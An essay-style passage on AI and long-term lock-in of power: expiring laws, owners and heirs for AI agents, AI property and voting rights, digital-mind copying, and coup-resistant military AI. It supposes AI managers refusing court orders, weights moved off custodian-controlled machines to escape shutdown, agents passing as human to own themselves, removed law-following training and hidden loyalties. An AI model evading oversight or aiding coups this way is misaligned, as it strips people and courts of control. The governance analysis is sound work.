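In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) proposes that major new laws and public institutions should also lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson made a similar argument when he wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation". Jefferson thought that every constitution and law naturally expired after 19 years, because he calculated from mortality tables that about half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead by then.

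MacAskill points out that this argument fails if the present generation is immortal. He suspects that over long enough periods, people should treat their own future selves as different people, who also deserve a fresh choice.

If AI speeds up change, 20 years may be too long for a law to last. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after computers had done a certain amount of work. Suppose a law expires once total computing since it took effect reaches a thousand times the first year's use. It would last about ten years if computing doubled every year, and about six if it doubled every six months.

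MacAskill's main example of a temporary agreement that worked is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Countries joined under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force after another four years. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He thinks this approach suits questions that nobody yet knows how to answer well, including what rights AI systems should have. The state bans on AI personhood, by contrast, have no expiry date.

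### Who decides at the end

An expiry date works only if the people who want the arrangement to end can still enforce it. Patell and Guest describe this difficulty for countries and call it the power shift problem. A promise may bind a country today because breaking it would have serious consequences, but the same consequences may seem trivial once AI has made that country much stronger. The people who made the promise may also have changed their minds or left office.

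The same could happen to a private owner. Suppose the founder's family gets a 20-year licence to run a country's ports and posts a bond worth 10 per cent of its fortune, which it forfeits if it refuses to leave. If the fortune grows by 18 per cent a year, the bond is worth less than 0.4 per cent of it when the licence ends. Making the penalty a percentage of the family's wealth at the end of the licence would keep it in proportion, but someone would still have to collect it.

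The Second Bank of the United States shows how an expiry date can help opponents defeat a powerful institution. Congress chartered the bank for 20 years in 1816. Its supporters passed an early renewal in 1832, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed it, and the charter lapsed in 1836. Jackson's veto was enough because renewal needed the approval of both houses of Congress and the president. If the charter had been permanent, he would have needed Congress to repeal it. But the bank had no army, and the government did not depend on it for food or electricity, so the comparison may not hold for an AI system with that kind of power.

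MacAskill warns that rivals could spend enormous resources competing for influence as a renewal approached. The founder's family would know the date decades ahead and could support friendly candidates throughout that time. Limits on renewal would therefore have to take effect before the family became too powerful to refuse.

Another approach, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, is to make the promise hard or impossible to break. For example, the founder's managers might run only on machines that shut down unless several independent custodians approve another year of operation. But if the heirs could move the weights to ordinary computers, the managers could run without the custodians' approval.

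### An owner for every agent

End dates in wills and laws do little to control an AI agent that keeps trading on a blockchain after its owner dies. To address this, Hu and Fangting's fictional standard for 2035 requires every such agent to have a human owner and a named heir. They also considered ending agents at their owner's death, which would fail where nobody can switch them off, and freeing them, which would leave nobody responsible.

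Under the standard, an official record of the owner's death opens a period in which the heir can claim the agent. If the heir does not claim it, verified humans vote to choose a new owner. If too few people vote, the agent passes to a commons that the community governs, much as property without an owner passes to the state.

Hu and Fangting tested the idea by playing its defenders and attackers in turn, with help from language models. The register of deaths was a weakness, because a false entry could transfer a living person's agents. Checks and waiting periods would reduce that danger, but each check relies on an official or a court, which blockchains were meant to make unnecessary. They conclude that the most serious weakness is proving that the owner is human, because an agent that could pass as a person could satisfy every rule and end up owning itself. Operators could also ignore the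 standard.

The standard is aimed at agents that nobody controls, but it could also make dynasties more secure. If every agent had to have an heir, a family would never lose one because someone forgot to pass on the key. Whoever ran the commons could also become powerful, because they would control the agents in it. If 1 per cent of agents lost their owners each year and a fifth of those went unclaimed, the commons would hold almost 10 per cent of the original agents after fifty years.

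Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, which would bar AI systems from serving as company executives, would assign responsibility more simply, by attributing everything an AI system earns or manages to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Calling a system "value locked" would not excuse its owner from liability for harm. The bill could also make a parent company liable if it deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying damages. But a "person" under the bill can be a company, so the bill does not guarantee that a human is responsible for every system. It also does not address what happens when an owner dies.

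### Whether AI systems should own property

More states may ban AI personhood. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's bill had cleared a Senate committee by 20 April. By contrast, Alexander and Caviola report that Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote *How to Count AIs*, argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could help the law hold those systems accountable.

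Suppose an AI system that owns nothing has a 30 per cent chance of stealing goods worth 100. The attempt is worth 30 to it, and it has no property to lose if it fails. Now suppose that it could earn 4 a year honestly and keep the money, and that it valued each year's earnings 5 per cent less than those of the year before. Its honest earnings would be worth

4 / (1 − 0.95) = 80,

so it would do better to obey the law. But if it became capable enough to have a 90 per cent chance of success, the theft would be worth 90. Property rights would then deter it least when it was most dangerous.

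MacAskill notes that if AI systems owned themselves, people would have to pay for their work. This could weaken the founder's family, which would have to pay its AI managers. He thinks self-ownership might also slow AI development and give the systems less reason to seize power, though it would probably need international agreement, because any country that acted alone would put its own companies at a disadvantage.

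The same rights could also let the founder leave the company directly to AI managers trained to follow her instructions, without a trust or human heirs. Those managers would never die, so no inheritance tax would fall due and no descendant could persuade a court to release the property. A ban on AI ownership would prevent this, but she could evade it by appointing a human trustee who always does what the managers recommend. Limiting how long AI systems could hold property would address her plan more directly.

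### Copies and votes

If AI systems also gained political rights, copying them would become a way to win elections. Shulman and Bostrom's work on digital minds implies that a society with such minds would have to limit either how fast they multiply or what each new copy is entitled to.

One option is to limit how fast digital minds can be copied. If their number doubled every month, a thousand digital minds would take about 16 months to reach 51 million, enough to outvote the 50 million humans in the earlier example. With a limit of one doubling every 25 years, this would take about 390 years.

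The state could instead require whoever makes a copy to pay for its upkeep. If a copy costs $4,380 a year and investments return 3 per cent after inflation, supporting it permanently takes a fund of $146,000. For 51 million copies, that comes to about $7.4 trillion. The requirement would protect public budgets but leave copying mainly to the rich, and it would limit copying less as computing got cheaper.

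If a mind and all its copies shared one vote, no one could gain votes by copying it. An owner could still train millions of slightly different minds with the same opinions, and officials would have to decide how different two minds must be to count separately.

Alexander and Caviola suggest that a ban on AI voting alone would address the danger better than a ban on every kind of legal status. A voting ban would be easy to administer and would do little harm if no AI system has interests that deserve a vote. But MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital. If he is right and some of them have such interests, a permanent ban would let a small human minority rule everyone else indefinitely.

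For now, copies matter more in business than in elections. A limit on the number of copies would be easy to evade, because a thousand copies running ten times as fast can do the work of ten thousand. Governments could limit computing hardware instead. MacAskill mentions international agreements to build only a certain number of chips or power stations each year. These would slow everyone down, but they could also protect owners who already had plenty of both.

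### Competition between owners

Competition law could stop the founder's trust from buying into new industries, but authorities usually judge a merger by its effect on particular markets. A trust that owned 5 per cent of every industry would own 5 per cent of the economy without dominating any industry. To prevent this, legislators would need to limit total holdings.

Interoperability rules, which require companies to let rival products work with their own, address a different advantage, a company's ability to keep customers because it knows their habits. Under such rules, a household could take its thermostat's records to another manufacturer, for example. The European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022 requires the largest online platforms to let users move their data elsewhere, and the largest messaging services to connect with competitors that ask.

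They help less against pooled learning, because one customer's records reveal little of what the founder's company learned from millions of deliveries. A government could make the company share all of its data, but the company would then have less reason to gather it, and customers would lose some privacy.

Competition between owners could also end if one of them claimed resources that nobody yet owns. MacAskill notes that the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A company or country with a brief technological lead might use that energy to outgrow everyone else permanently without fighting. A 2015 US law already lets American companies own what they extract from asteroids. MacAskill suggests restrictions that would take effect only when needed, such as when the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept such a rule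 now because most consider rapid expansion into space very unlikely.

### Systems that refuse

All these rules depend on someone carrying them out. If a court ordered the founder's managers to sell the company and they refused because they followed only the terms of her trust, every time limit would work only if the state could overpower them. MacAskill supports rules that would make AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups.

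Systems that followed the law would preserve the courts' power over old trusts, but they would not protect people from bad laws. If the family persuaded legislators to make its trust permanent, the managers could keep the family in power without breaking any law. Anyone who held the weights might also remove the training that made the system refuse to break the law. MacAskill therefore recommends thorough testing and security strong enough to restrict even senior executives' access to the systems.

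He would also have armies buy AI from several companies. Suppose each company's model has a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that makes it obey an illegal order. If the army uses one model, a coup has a 10 per cent chance of getting the help it needs. If the army uses five models and a coup needs at least three of them, the chance is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the flaws are independent. Companies that train their models in similar ways may give them similar flaws.

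Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties in AI models and check who has access to them. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third American state, after California and New York, to impose comprehensive safety and transparency rules on developers of the most powerful systems, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois raises the bar for frontier AI governance* (2026). Such rules may help outsiders notice a dangerous model, but they do not target a freight company that only uses AI, and transparency alone does not limit how long a family can keep its systems.

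### The case for lasting institutions

Some arrangements are worth keeping for a very long time. The Forethought paper on lock-in gives basic human rights as an example and argues that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from becoming permanent. It also suggests that rivals who don't trust each other to keep a compromise could jointly build AI systems to enforce it.

An expiry date could weaken such a compromise. Suppose two countries each gain 3 a year from a treaty, and either could cheat for a one-time gain of 10, after which the treaty collapses. With ten years left, keeping the treaty is worth 30. With three years left, it is worth only 9, so both would rather cheat. Each country can foresee this and may cheat a year earlier, before the other does, which gives the other a reason to cheat earlier still.

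Expiry dates can also weaken institutions that restrain the powerful. If a regulator needed renewal every 20 years and had a 90 per cent chance each time, it would have only a 59 per cent chance of surviving five renewals. A founder's family that opposed the regulator would need to block renewal only once. Expiry is therefore better suited to a licence or a monopoly than to a right or a body that protects rights.

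But a body strong enough to restrain every dynasty might itself become permanent. In a passage Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger. He expects values to converge much faster under a central power that limits competition than under competition, and he suspects many people want such a power because they are already sure their own values are best.

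MacAskill recognises a version of this risk. He warns that an international project to build advanced AI could gradually become something like a world government, and he prefers plans that divide power among several companies or democratic countries. The Forethought paper suggests an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The founder could build the same exception into her trust by letting her living descendants change any instruction by a two-thirds vote. Her managers would then protect the company from thieves and from their own mistakes, but her ban on weapons would end if two-thirds of the family voted to lift it.
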